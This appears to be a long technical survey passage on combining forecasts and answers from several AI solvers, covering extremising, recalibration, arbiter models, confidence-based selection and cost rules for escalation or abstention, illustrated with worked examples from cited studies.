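*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes two sources of underconfidence. The first is that each forecaster lacks information that others have, as in the two-signal example. The second is random error near the ends of the probability scale. A forecast of 0.9 has more room to be too low than too high, so random errors pull the average towards 0.5. Suppose the right forecast is 0.9 and three solvers give 0.98, 0.90 and 0.67, where the first and last differ from 0.9 by about the same amount in log-odds. Their mean is 0.85, but their median and their log-odds average are both about 0.9.

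Random error can also make an individual solver overconfident, and averaging then corrects it without any extremising. Suppose a model's ideal forecast $q$ is calibrated, but each run reports $q$ plus an independent random error with mean zero and variance $v$. For each run, $E[p_i(Y-p_i)]=-v$, which means the run is overconfident. The expected spread among $n$ runs is $v(n-1)/n$, so

$$E[m(Y-m)]=-v+\frac{n-1}{n}v=-\frac{v}{n}.$$

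With ten runs, averaging removes nine tenths of the overconfidence. Here the solvers are overconfident by almost exactly as much as they disagree. (The assumption of zero-mean errors fails near 0 and 1, where the scale effect described by Baron and colleagues matters.)

The same spread can therefore need different treatment depending on its cause. A plain average may be enough if ten runs of one model differ at random, but the average needs extremising if ten solvers differ because each has found separate evidence. Comparing disagreement within and between models gives only a rough guide to which case applies, because two runs of the same model may find different web pages.

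If the solvers share both their information and their overconfidence, the pooled forecast needs the opposite correction, *anti-extremising*, which makes it less extreme. Suppose two copies of a solver always agree, and claims to which they give 0.8 are true only 70% of the time. Their average is still 0.8, and the right coefficient is 0.61. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) examines when each correction is appropriate.

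### Recalibrating before or after pooling

Labelled questions can determine the direction and size of the correction, provided the correction is fitted to the pooled forecast. In the two-signal example, recalibrating each solver before pooling would change nothing, because both are already calibrated. Recalibrating their average would move it from 0.8 to 0.94.

One map designed for this is the *beta-transformed linear pool*. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, credits it to the same 2010 paper by Ranjan and Gneiting. It applies the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution to the weighted average:

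$$\hat p=B_{\alpha,\beta}\Bigl(\sum_i w_ip_i\Bigr).$$

With $\alpha=\beta=1$ the average is unchanged. With $\alpha=\beta=3$ an average of 0.8 becomes 0.942, which is almost exactly right for two independent signals. Unequal values allow an asymmetric correction. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) notes that the method also works on a single forecast, as another recalibration map. The paper's theorem for several forecasts guarantees only that some choice of parameters gives the right overall spread, which is weaker than calibration at every probability. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) therefore overstates the result in saying that the method will produce a calibrated forecast.

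In *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, Rahaman and Thiery (2020) averaged the probabilities of thirty separately trained image classifiers on each of three datasets, without such a correction. The averages were consistently less confident than the individual networks. This improves calibration when the networks are overconfident, as they often are, but worsens it when they are calibrated or underconfident.

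Averaging worsened calibration in networks trained with mixup, a technique that blends pairs of images and their labels and tends to make networks underconfident. On the CIFAR-100 image dataset, averaging raised expected calibration error (ECE) from 3.3% to 5.5% with one way of producing the set of networks and from 4.9% to 9.1% with another. The proposed remedy is to average the probabilities first and then fit a single temperature on held-out data. When training data were scarce, this could halve ECE compared with averaging alone.

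Wu and Gales (2021) give a simple argument for the same order in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*. Suppose three solvers choose between A and B. Two give A a probability of 0.6, and the third gives B 0.7, which leaves 0.3 for A. The solvers' average confidence in their own answers is 0.63, but averaging their probabilities gives a pooled confidence of 0.50. Pooled confidence cannot exceed the solvers' average confidence. If the solvers are calibrated, their average confidence equals their average accuracy. So if the pooled answers are more accurate than the average solver's, the pooled confidence must be too low.

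Fredsgaard and Schmidt later compared several ways of fitting a temperature on image, graph, tabular and text tasks. One method fits a separate temperature to each network. Another applies a shared temperature to every network before averaging, choosing the value that gives the best average forecast. This second method performed about as well as scaling after averaging, so the choice of what to optimise seems to matter more than whether the temperature is applied before or after averaging. However, only scaling before averaging can change which answer gets the highest probability.

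### Climate forecasts with worse calibration than their members

In *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, McAfee and Barnes (2025) observed this effect in networks that were already well calibrated. The networks predicted the El Niño–Southern Oscillation, a recurring warming and cooling of the tropical Pacific. Each network took three months of sea temperature, ocean heat and wind data from climate simulations as input and gave probabilities for four phases of the cycle in each of the next 24 months. The team trained three ensembles of 100 networks on different periods and tested them on simulations not used in training.

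Averaged over all 24 months, each ensemble scored better than all of its members. However, its ECE was worse than almost all of theirs. The ensembles were still well calibrated in absolute terms, but they gave too little probability to the answers they rated most likely, mainly in forecasts for the next few months.

Wu and Gales's argument explains why. Averaging made the predictions more accurate but couldn't make them more confident, and the members weren't overconfident to begin with. For forecasts up to about three months ahead, the ensemble was more accurate than its best member but had a worse Brier score. This doesn't contradict the spread identity, which guarantees an improvement only over the average member.

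The researchers then fitted a separate temperature to the averaged probabilities for each forecast month, using held-out simulations. This brought the ensembles' ECE within the range of their members' ECE, and the ensembles' Brier scores were no longer worse at short range.

Part of the short-range problem came from training each network to predict all 24 months at once. When McAfee and Barnes trained sets of ten networks for a single forecast month, the ensemble beat every member on the Brier score. But the underconfidence remained, so the original training method was not its only cause.

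In the study's simulations of future warming, the networks disagreed more and averaging improved their scores by more. But the individual networks also became less accurate, and the spread didn't reliably show where their errors grew most. A large spread means averaging will do much better than using one solver, but the averaged forecast may still be poor.

### Language-model forecasts of future events

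*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested both extremising and averaging with GPT-5.1, which could search the web. The test had 243 questions from prediction markets and 1,344 from datasets such as economic time series, and the overall score weighted the two groups equally.

The extremising test used a fixed coefficient of $\sqrt3$ (about 1.73), a convention from an earlier system called the AIA Forecaster. Yuan and colleagues call this Platt scaling, but they didn't fit the coefficient to labelled questions. They also trained a smaller model to revise each forecast after reading forecasts and reasoning for related questions.

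The error in the second column below is the squared difference between 1 and the sum of the probabilities of an event and its opposite. One can measure it without knowing any outcomes.

| Forecast | Brier score | Error for opposites |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 0.1517 | 0.0468 |
| Extremised with $a=\sqrt3$ | 0.1542 | 0.0756 |
| Average of ten runs | 0.1417 | 0.0112 |
| Revised by the trained model | 0.1375 | 0.0052 |
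| Revised without seeing the reasoning | 0.1476 | 0.0070 |

Extremising with a fixed coefficient raised the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542, which is 1.7% worse, while averaging ten runs improved it by 6.6%. The increase is small, and the paper's significance tests compare each method with the trained model rather than the original forecast, so the result is stronger evidence that the fixed coefficient didn't help than that it did harm.

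The other column suggests a reason. With one run, the probabilities of an event and its opposite typically added up to about 22 percentage points more or less than 1. Averaging ten runs would remove nine tenths of the squared error due to independent noise but none of that due to a stable bias, so the drop from 0.0468 to 0.0112 implies that about 85% of the squared inconsistency was random. Extremising a forecast this noisy amplifies the noise along with the evidence, while averaging reduces the noise, as in the model of repeated runs above.

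It isn't entirely clear which forecast Yuan and colleagues extremised. They call it an ensemble mean in one passage, but their formula uses the original single forecast, and the comparison score, 0.1517, is also for that forecast. If they extremised the single forecast, the result counts against applying $\sqrt3$ to a single run but doesn't show whether extremising the ten-run average would help.

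The trained model had the lowest Brier score, but its lead over the ten-run average was not statistically significant ($p=0.21$). It did significantly better when given the reasoning than when given only the probabilities, which suggests that the reasoning contains useful information that an average of the numbers loses. Another version, given ten runs of the same question instead of forecasts for related ones, scored 0.1382.

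In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) ran a forecasting system using Gemini 3.1 Pro several times on 400 questions from the same benchmark. The averaged forecasts improved as the number of runs grew, and averaging log-odds worked slightly better than averaging probabilities. Murphy also fitted a coefficient that could pull the log-odds average towards a probability of 0.5, but the best value was 1, which leaves the average unchanged. The method didn't allow values above 1, so it couldn't test whether extremising would have been better. In a separate comparison, fitted Platt scaling gave no clear overall improvement for Gemini, though early tests with another model, Kimi K2.5, showed small gains.

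For repeated runs of one model, a sensible starting point is therefore a plain or log-odds average with no extremising. For solvers that use different evidence, record the average log-odds on labelled questions and fit

$$\hat p=\sigma(a\bar\ell+b),$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the average of the solvers' log-odds. This is Platt scaling applied to the pooled forecast. The slope $a$ can extremise or anti-extremise, and the intercept $b$ can account for a prior other than 0.5. In the example with a base rate of 10%, $a=2$ and $b=2.20$ turn two forecasts of 0.3 into 0.62. Keep the fitted map only if it beats $a=1$ and $b=0$ on held-out questions.

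## Letting a model choose or write the final answer

Votes and pooling formulas don't use the solvers' reasoning. An arbiter can use that reasoning to overrule a wrong majority, but it may also overrule a correct one.

### When an arbiter beats a vote

If all the solvers agree, an arbiter that can only choose among their answers has nothing to decide. Whether it beats a vote therefore depends on the disputed questions. Let $m$ be the majority's accuracy on those questions, $h$ the share of them on which at least one solver is right, and $s$ the rate at which the arbiter picks a right answer when there is one. The arbiter beats the vote if

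$$hs > m.$$

Suppose the solvers disagree on 40 questions. The majority is right on 20 of them, and at least one solver is right on 32. To beat the majority vote, the arbiter must pick the right answer on more than 20 of those 32 questions, or more than 62.5%.

The majority is right on 20 of those 32 questions, and only a minority is right on the other 12. If the arbiter rejects the majority's correct answer on 10% of the 20, it loses 2 questions and must get at least 3 of the 12 right to beat the majority vote. If it does so on 30%, it loses 6 and must get at least 7 right.

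An arbiter that writes its own answer can also be right when every solver is wrong. If it gets a share $g$ of those questions right, the condition becomes

$$hs + (1-h)g > m,$$

where $s$ now counts any right final answer to a question that some solver got right. In the example, solving 2 of the other 8 questions lowers the requirement to more than 18 of the 32, or 56.25%.

This freedom can also introduce errors if the arbiter reads unanimous answers. Suppose the panel is unanimous and right on 50 more questions. If the arbiter replaces 4% of those answers with wrong ones, it loses 2 questions, which cancels the 2 it gained. Calling the arbiter only on disputed questions prevents this, but also stops it from correcting errors that all the solvers share. A high $g$ also doesn't show that the candidates helped. On questions that every candidate got wrong, Farmanfarmaian's arbiter solved fewer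 than the same model did without seeing any candidates.

### How often to overrule the majority

In *ARBITER*, Cai, Kulik and Choudhury (2026) studied how to select correct minority answers without overturning correct majority answers. They sampled 24 solutions to each question from three small open models on three sets of mathematics questions. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, the majority was right on 94.54% of questions, and one of the two most common answers was right on 97.27%. Always choosing correctly between those two answers would therefore fix 36 of the 1,319 questions. The majority was already right on 1,247, so switching to the wrong answer on just 3% of those would lose more correct answers than perfect selection could gain.

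Most of the methods the team tried did worse than the vote, including having the model review its own solutions or judge between groups of solutions, and ranking solutions by the model's internal activity. The method that worked starts with the vote and adds two kinds of evidence from the same model. In *framed* attempts, the model writes its interpretation of the question before solving it. In *guided* attempts, it receives an interpretation taken from one group of solutions and works out the answer again.

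Let $b_1$ and $b_2$ be the votes for the leading answer and its main rival, and let $f_1, f_2$ and $g_1, g_2$ be the numbers of framed and guided attempts that end at each. The method switches to the rival if

$$\ln\frac{b_2+1}{b_1+1}+r_f\ln\frac{f_2+1}{f_1+1}+r_g\ln\frac{g_2+1}{g_1+1}>0.$$

The weights $r_f$ and $r_g$ are the shares of framed and guided attempts, respectively, that end at either of the two answers, so each kind of attempt counts for less when more of its attempts end at other answers.

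In the paper's example, A leads B by 18 votes to 4. The framed attempts favour B by 13 to 8, and the guided attempts favour B by 4 to 0. With both weights at 1, the three terms are −1.34, 0.44 and 1.61 and sum to 0.72, so the method switches to B. The four guided attempts outweigh A's 14-vote lead because the formula uses the ratio of votes within each kind of evidence.

Across the nine combinations of model and question set, the method changed 168 answers. It corrected 78 wrong answers, made 35 right ones wrong and replaced 55 wrong answers with other wrong ones. The net gain was 43 correct answers out of 6,267, or 0.7 percentage points. Only one combination, Llama 3.1 8B on the competition problems in MATH-500, showed a gain clearly larger than chance by itself, with 19 answers corrected and 4 made wrong.

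The method also uses more computation than the vote it outperforms. In a side test on GSM8K, 56 ordinary samples did no better than 24, so the extra sampling alone probably doesn't explain the gain. But the experiments cover only small models and mathematics. Cai and colleagues also warn that the score isn't a calibrated probability, because the framed and guided attempts come from the same model and can repeat its mistakes.

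### Why arbiters accept familiar mistakes

An arbiter is especially likely to accept a wrong answer that it might have given itself. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how models respond to a proposed answer. If a model on its own gives answer $y$ with probability $q(y)$, they describe its probability after reading the proposal as

$$p(y)\propto q(y)^{w}\,e^{\phi(y)}.$$

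The term $\phi$ is the boost to the proposed answer, and is zero for every other answer. The exponent $w$ is the weight the model gives its initial view. Bayes' rule requires $w=1$, but nine models tested on arithmetic had values between 0.20 and 0.65, so they gave their initial views too little weight.

Suppose an arbiter on its own gives the right answer 60% of the time, a typical mistake 30% of the time and an unusual mistake 2% of the time. Suppose also that $w=0.5$ and the boost triples the odds. If a solver proposes the typical mistake, its odds against the right answer become $3\sqrt{0.30/0.60}=2.1$, so the arbiter will probably adopt it. If the solver proposes the unusual mistake, those odds are $3\sqrt{0.02/0.60}=0.55$, and the arbiter will probably keep the right answer.

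To test this, Kawada and Kellis sampled each model's answers to find its most common wrong answer to each problem. They then proposed to the model either that answer or a wrong number of similar size that it had not produced. Gemma 4 31B adopted its own mistake 65.4% of the time and the other wrong numbers 6.4% of the time. Two 70-billion-parameter Llama models adopted their own mistakes 99% of the time and the other numbers about 65% of the time. All nine models adopted their own mistakes more often, though the difference was only 6 percentage points for Qwen3-4B, which accepted nearly everything.

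In these tests, the model saw one proposed answer at a time, attributed to a user or a tool, so the results may not apply to an arbiter that reads a whole panel's answers. If they do, they suggest that an arbiter will be least able to reject errors from solvers that resemble it. Measuring how strongly a candidate arbiter's errors correlate with the solvers' errors can help in finding a better one, just as it can in choosing another panel member.

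Whether a candidate answer helps also depends on how often the arbiter is right without it. Showing a model a wrong number close to the right one raised its accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6% on problems it almost never solved alone, but lowered it from 76.3% to 22.4% on problems it usually solved.

If $G$ is the arbiter's accuracy alone, $P_+$ its accuracy with a right candidate and $P_-$ its accuracy with a wrong one, then a candidate that is right with probability $r$ helps only if

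$$rP_+ + (1-r)P_- > G.$$

In the second case, if a correct candidate would raise the arbiter's accuracy to 95%, the candidate must be correct more than 74% of the time. Otherwise, the arbiter would do better to solve the problem alone.

An arbiter may adopt a wrong candidate even when told to check the candidates. On logic problems, when models had correctly rejected a proposed answer in a separate check, they still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when solving the problem. It might be safer to run the check as a separate call and have a fixed rule remove rejected candidates, although this would also remove correct answers that the check wrongly rejects.

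The model's choice also depends on how the prompt presents the candidates. All nine models adopted more wrong answers when the prompt attributed the answers to a tool rather than a user. A user's report of what a calculator showed was more persuasive than a user's statement of belief. The order of two proposals also affected the outcome. An arbitration prompt should therefore describe every candidate in the same way, and the call is worth repeating with the candidates in a different order.

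### Choosing the most confident solver

Simply taking the most confident solver's answer can avoid these problems. However, that solver's confidence may no longer be right once we know what the other solvers said.

Suppose two calibrated solvers use independent evidence and give opposite answers to a two-option question, each with 0.8 confidence. If both options were equally likely beforehand, the evidence cancels out and each answer has a 50% chance of being right. Whichever solver the rule chooses, its stated confidence is 30 percentage points too high.

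An overall calibration check can miss this problem because overconfidence on disputed questions can cancel underconfidence on the rest. As in the earlier two-signal example, suppose the solvers disagree on 32% of questions and are right 94% of the time when they agree. Over all questions, the chosen answer is right 80% of the time, which exactly matches the stated confidence.

Choosing the highest confidence can also cause overconfidence overall. Suppose two solvers always give the same answer but test it in different ways. The two tests are independent, and each passes on half the questions. The answer is right 90% of the time if both tests pass, 70% if one passes and 50% if neither does. Each solver sees only its own test, so it is calibrated if it states 80% confidence after a pass and 60% after a failure.

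A rule that keeps the higher confidence reports 0.8 on three quarters of the questions, where the answer is right 77% of the time. It reports 0.6 on the rest, where the answer is right 50% of the time. Its average confidence is 0.75, but its accuracy is 0.70. The rule is overconfident because it ignores the lower confidence, which is also evidence about the answer.

These examples assume that the solvers' confidences mean the same thing. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) examines this assumption by comparing confidence judgements from twenty frontier models on six benchmarks. The negative result in its title is a reason to test whether the more confident of two models is more likely to be right before using confidence to choose between them.

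One alternative is to learn how informative each model's confidence is. *Metacognitive Sensitivity for Test-Time Dynamic Model Selection* uses meta-d′, a measure from psychology of how reliably a model's confidence predicts its accuracy. A selection rule uses this measure to learn which model to trust on a given task. A consistently confident model would then gain no advantage unless its confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

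### Scoring every answer with every model

A model's confidence can also come from the probabilities it gives to the words of an answer. These likelihoods are hard to compare between models, because one model may give high probabilities to almost anything it writes. Agrawal, Aralikatti and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Answer Selection for Improved Reasoning in Multi-LLM Systems*, therefore have every model score every answer. For an answer with $T$ tokens (words or parts of words), let $L_i$ be the logarithm of the probability that model $i$ gives to the whole answer. With $N$ models, the score is

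$$\frac{L_1+L_2+\dots+L_N}{N\,T}.$$

Dividing by $T$ stops long answers from scoring lower merely because they contain more tokens.

Suppose model A gives its own answer an average log-likelihood of −0.2 per token, and model B gives its own answer −0.4. If each answer is scored only by the model that wrote it, A's answer has the higher score. But if B gives A's answer −1.2 and A gives B's answer −0.6, averaging the two models' scores gives −0.7 for A's answer and −0.5 for B's, so B's answer has the higher score.

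The paper calls this score "calibrated", meaning comparable across models. The score isn't a probability of being right, and the results cover only accuracy. Scoring takes little compute because the models only read finished answers, but it requires the models' token probabilities, which some providers don't reveal.

Agrawal and colleagues use the score only when there is no clear majority. They argue that models are very unlikely to agree on the same wrong answer, but Kim, Garg and colleagues measured high rates of shared errors. So the method can improve how a panel settles a tie, but it doesn't correct wrong majorities.

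The team tested the method on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5, Ministral and Llama 3.1. The last column below shows the accuracy of the strongest model, Qwen, when it was resampled for the same total number of runs.

| Test | Three models, random tie-breaking | Three models, likelihood score | Qwen resampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, no debate | 76.2% | 77.2% | 82.6% |
| GSM8K, after a debate | 81.0% | 84.9% | 82.6% |
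| ARC-Challenge, no debate | 83.9% | 89.0% | 85.9% |

The score beat random tie-breaking in all three tests and lifted the mixed panel above the best single model in two of them. But random tie-breaking is a weak baseline when one model is known to be strongest. Siding with Qwen in every tie would be just as simple, and the paper doesn't report how well that works.

Some of the paper's other results contain errors. For one run of each model on GSM8K, it gives 70% as an upper bound on accuracy but reports 71% for the version that scores every question. On six subjects from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the score's accuracies without debate average 56.5%, but the paper reports 57.9%, so the gain over random tie-breaking is 2.0 points, not the reported 3.4.

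A likelihood score has much the same weakness as an arbiter that accepts familiar mistakes, because all the models may assign a high likelihood to a common misconception.

### Merging forecasts and settling disputes

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) compares several kinds of arbiter for forecasting events. The system, from Bridgewater AIA Labs, runs ten solvers separately. Each searches the news, reasons about what it finds and gives a probability. The table shows Brier scores on 498 questions from the ForecastBench benchmark.

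| Way of producing the final forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Plain average of the ten forecasts | 0.1140 |
| A model picks the best of the ten | 0.1191 |
| A model reads the ten and writes a new forecast | 0.1168 |
| A supervisor searches for facts in dispute | 0.1125 |

Both arbiters that only read the forecasts did worse than the average. Picking the "best" forecast was about as good as taking one at random, which scored 0.1182 in one of the paper's comparisons and 0.1199 in another. The model that wrote a new forecast did slightly better. After reading the models' reasoning, Alur and colleagues concluded that the models gave too much weight to outliers. An outlier may come with a striking argument, but it may also result from misreading a source or starting from the wrong base rate.

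The supervisor has a narrower job:

1. It reads the ten solvers' reasoning and identifies where they disagree.
2. It searches for facts that could settle those disagreements, such as how often similar events have happened.
3. It writes a new forecast and rates its confidence that the change is in the right direction as high, medium or low.
4. The system uses the new forecast only if that confidence is high. Otherwise it keeps the average.

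This method, like that of Cai and colleagues, defaults to the panel's combined answer. Unlike a model that only rereads the ten forecasts, the supervisor can also bring in evidence that no solver had. If the solvers disagree about when a bridge opened, for example, the supervisor might look up a newspaper report that one of them mentioned.

The supervisor improved on the plain average by only 0.0015, or about 1.3%. The experiment also changed two things at once, by letting the supervisor search and letting the system discard the supervisor's forecast. We can't tell how much of the gain came from the search without testing a model that merges the forecasts without searching, while the system still discards its low-confidence changes.

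Searching also risks leaks, because the outcomes of the events in these questions later became public. Alur and colleagues estimate that 1.65% of search results revealed information from after the forecast date. In their most pessimistic check, correcting for this worsened the Brier score by 0.0007. However, that check left out what they call the consistency analysis, which appears to be the supervisor's step, so it may not cover leaks in the supervisor's searches.

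A statistical correction improved the Brier score more than four times as much as the supervisor did. The team found that the models' forecasts were too close to 0.5, so it multiplied the log-odds of each combined forecast by $\sqrt3$, which turns 0.60 into 0.67. This lowered the average's Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Fitting the multiplier on the benchmark itself gave a similar score, 0.1071, while fitting it on a different set of questions gave 0.1104.

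The full system, with both the supervisor and the correction, also scored 0.1076. The published figures therefore don't show that the supervisor still helps once the average has been corrected. The correction isn't safe to reuse without testing, because Yuan and colleagues found no benefit from the same coefficient with GPT-5.1.

### Why less disagreement isn't better calibration

Some studies judge an arbiter partly by how much disagreement it removes. Rahman and Qian (2026), in *Metacognitive Arbitration as Uncertainty Compression in Multi-Agent Language Models*, present a system called MC-MAS, in which solvers propose answers independently and an arbiter then criticises and consolidates them. They evaluated it on four reasoning benchmarks with several models, using three measures besides accuracy:

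- *semantic novelty*, or how much new meaning the arbiter adds to what the solvers wrote;
- *entropy reduction*, or how much less spread out the answers are after arbitration;
- *overconfident errors*, or wrong answers given with high confidence.

The arbiter added little new content but consistently reduced entropy and overconfident errors. Rahman and Qian conclude that arbitration mainly selects and compresses information the solvers have already produced. The accuracy gains were modest and depended on the dataset, according to the abstract, which gives no figures.

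Low novelty fits the finding that arbiters usually have more to gain from choosing well than from inventing answers. The fall in entropy is weaker evidence, because any procedure that ends with one answer removes disagreement. If five solvers split 3–1–1, the entropy of their answers is 0.95 nats, and it falls to zero whether the final answer comes from a careful arbiter, a plain vote or a random draw.

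Running the arbiter several times on the same candidates doesn't solve this problem. An arbiter that always picks the first candidate gives the same answer every time, so its final answers have zero entropy, but it is no more accurate than whichever solver the prompt lists first. Entropy reduction measures how decisive an arbiter is, while calibration also depends on how often it is right.

Counting overconfident errors is more informative because it checks answers against the correct ones, but an arbiter can lower the count by stating lower confidence. Suppose an overconfident error is any wrong answer given with confidence above 0.9. An arbiter that gives 100 answers at 0.95 confidence and gets 80 right makes 20 such errors. If it states 0.6 every time instead, it makes none, but its expected calibration error rises from 0.15 to 0.20 because its confidence is now further from its 80% accuracy.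 A study that reports overconfident errors should therefore also report how often the arbiter is right at each confidence level.

### What confidence to attach to the arbiter's answer

An arbiter's stated confidence may not reflect much of the disagreement it has settled. *PropUQ-MAS* (2026) finds that the confidence of the last model in a system can miss errors inherited from earlier models. The paper combines the final model's uncertainty with that of the models it relied on, accounting for how far it accepted their output. Across the paper's tests, this raised AUROC by a median of 7.32%, which would turn an AUROC of 0.70 into about 0.75. AUROC measures only how well the scores rank answers, so they may still need recalibration.

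A simpler approach is to record what the arbiter did with the panel's vote. Suppose the arbiter in the opening example can write its own answers, and its decisions on the 40 disputed questions turn out as follows:

| Arbiter's decision | Questions | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the majority's answer | 26 | 18 | 69% |
| Switched to a minority answer | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| Wrote a new answer | 4 | 1 | 25% |

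The arbiter gets 25 of the 40 answers right and the vote gets 20, but a confidence of 0.625 for every answer would be far too high for the ones the arbiter wrote itself. Assigning a separate probability to each of the three decisions would fix that, given enough data. With only ten switches, the 60% figure could be off by about 30 points either way. Reducing its standard error to 5 points would take about 96 switches, or nearly 400 disputed questions at the same rate of switching.

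## Deciding when to sample more, escalate or abstain

Once a panel's answer has a probability attached, the system can accept the answer, run more solvers, pass the question to a stronger model or a person (*escalation*), or give no answer (*abstention*). The best choice depends on how serious a mistake would be and whether the next step could change the outcome.

### The cost rule

Let $p$ be the probability that the answer is right, $L$ the cost of a wrong answer and $c$ the cost of the next step. If the next step always produces the right answer, it is cheaper to accept when

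$$L(1-p)<c,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>1-\frac{c}{L}.$$

If an error costs 10 and human review costs 2, the system should accept an answer without review when its probability of being correct is above 0.8. Accepting an answer at 0.9 costs 1 on average, which is less than the cost of review, while accepting one at 0.7 costs 3.

A reviewer who is wrong 5% of the time costs 2.5 per question once those errors are counted, so the threshold drops to 0.75. If leaving the user without an answer costs 1.5, abstaining costs less than review, and the threshold rises to 0.85. *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025) similarly adds up the costs of errors on the questions the system answers, of computing, and of handing questions to a person. Its system sends a question to a larger model when confidence is low and to a person when uncertainty is high.

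The rule needs calibrated probabilities. If answers that a panel rates at 0.85 are correct only 70% of the time, the system accepts them at an average loss of 3, when the loss from review would have been 2.

When nobody can quantify the harm of an error, one can set a maximum error rate instead. *From Deferral to Learning* (2025) describes how to use labelled questions to find a threshold that keeps the error rate below that maximum with high probability. The observed error rate isn't enough to choose the threshold, because the true rate may be higher. If 4 of 200 accepted answers are wrong, the observed rate is 2%, but the true rate could be as high as about 4.5% at 95% confidence. Trying many thresholds on the same questions widens that margin.

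### Paying for one more opinion

Suppose a panel has 0.70 confidence in an answer to a two-option question. Accepting the answer has an expected loss of 3, and sending it to review has a loss of 2. Consulting another solver, which is right 85% of the time and errs independently, adds a loss of 0.5.

The new solver agrees with the panel when both are right or both are wrong:

$$0.70\times0.85+0.30\times0.15=0.64.$$

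After agreement, the answer is right with probability $0.595/0.64=0.93$, so the system accepts it. After disagreement, the better-supported answer is the new solver's, at 0.71, and the question goes to review. The expected cost is

$$0.5+10\times0.045+2\times0.36=1.67,$$

where 0.045 is the chance that both are wrong. This is cheaper than escalating at once. The extra solver would still be worth running at any price up to 0.83, or at a price of 0.5 with any accuracy above about 76%.

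If the extra solver copies the leading answer, its agreement adds no information. Confidence stays at 0.70, so the system still has to escalate, and the total cost is 2.5, including 0.5 for the extra solver. If the system instead treats the copy as an independent solver, it accepts the answer at a supposed confidence of 0.93, and the expected cost rises to 3.5.

If the system accepts every agreement and the extra solver copies the panel on more than 18% of questions, escalating at once is cheaper than consulting the extra solver. Copying at that rate produces an error correlation of about 0.22, below the average of 0.39 among the models in Kohli's panel. The comparison is rough because Kohli's figure covers easy and hard questions together, while the 0.22 applies only to questions at 0.70 confidence. The calculation also assumes that the extra solver is 85% accurate on those questions, which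 are probably harder than average.

Considering only the next vote can miss cases where buying several is worthwhile. Suppose confidence is 0.50, and independent solvers that are right 75% of the time cost 0.2 each. One more vote raises confidence in the better answer to only 0.75, below the 0.8 needed to avoid review, so the question goes to review either way. Two more votes agree 62.5% of the time, and when they do, confidence rises to 0.90. Buying both votes costs 1.78 on average, including later reviews and errors, compared with 2 for immediate review.

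The general problem is *optimal stopping*, which means deciding after each observation whether to stop or use more resources to get another. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) treats escalation this way and relates it to Wald's sequential test, which collects observations until the evidence favours one hypothesis strongly enough. In the paper's setting, a weaker model estimates while still writing whether its answer will be correct, and it can hand over the task before finishing.

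### When confidence alone is enough

A stronger model isn't a perfect reviewer, so low confidence in the first answer is not by itself a reason to call it. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, prove that the best rule depends on both models. If they are right on question $x$ with probabilities $q_1(x)$ and $q_2(x)$, escalate when

$$q_2(x)-q_1(x)>\frac{c}{L}.$$

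If an error costs 10 and using a stronger model costs 1, escalation is worthwhile only when it raises the probability of a correct answer by more than 0.1. Suppose neither model's training data includes the opening date of an obscure bridge, and the first model would be right with probability 0.40 and the stronger one with probability 0.45. On a long calculation, the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.95. Only the calculation is worth escalating, but a rule based on the first model's confidence would escalate the bridge question first.

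Confidence alone works as well as the best rule if questions with higher $q_1$ always gain less from escalation. This happens when the second model has the same chance of being right on every question. With a perfect reviewer, for example, the best rule is the threshold above, known as Chow's rule.

Jitkrittum and colleagues identify three cases where confidence can fail:

- The second model is a specialist, so it is better on some questions and worse on others.
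- Some labels are random, so neither model can do well on those questions.
- The questions in use differ from those in training, which makes the first model's confidence misleading.

An experiment with image classifiers demonstrated the first case. When the second network had trained on all the images, using its confidence as well as the first network's made little difference. When it had trained on every dog image but only 2% or 4% of the others, using both was much better, because relying on the first network's confidence alone meant sending the second network images it couldn't recognise.

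The second model's confidence is only available after running it, so it can't be used to decide whether to run it. The proposed alternative is a small network that uses the first model's output to predict the gain from running the second. This network helped in all three cases, but it overfitted its training data in one test with a partly specialised second model.

Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, extends the analysis to language models. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the two models' accuracies. Let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be the AUROCs of the *first* model's confidence for predicting whether the first and the second model, respectively, are right. Averaged over all escalation rates, the accuracy gain from escalating by confidence instead of at random is

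$$a_1(1-a_1)\bigl(A_1-\tfrac12\bigr)-a_2(1-a_2)\bigl(A_2-\tfrac12\bigr).$$

Suppose the models are right 60% and 80% of the time and $A_1$ is 0.80. If $A_2$ is 0.60, the gain is 5.6 percentage points. If $A_2$ is also 0.80, the gain falls to 2.4 points, because the first model's confidence then mostly reflects difficulty that both models share. An AUROC measured on the first model alone is therefore a poor guide to how useful its confidence is for escalation.

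Bouchard tested sequences of models drawn from a pool of eight on five benchmarks, using nine scores for deciding when to escalate to the next model. Using up to two models raised accuracy by 2.1 to 8.2 points over the best single model at the same budget. In 118 of 135 comparisons, allowing three or more models did not improve on allowing two, and the gain was never more than 0.43 points. A third model helped on four benchmarks when simulated scores had an AUROC of 0.9 and reflected only the current model's correctness. This benefit disappeared when the scores had the same AUROC but also reflected difficulty shared across models.

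The results also support directly predicting the gain, meaning how much better the next model would do. Two of the scores used the same embeddings of prompt and response, but one predicted this gain and the other predicted whether the current model was right. In cascades of up to two models, predicting the gain did better on four benchmarks, by 1.3 to 2.7 points, and about equally well on MMLU. In longer cascades, however, predicting the gain often did worst, which is consistent with the overfitting in the image experiments.

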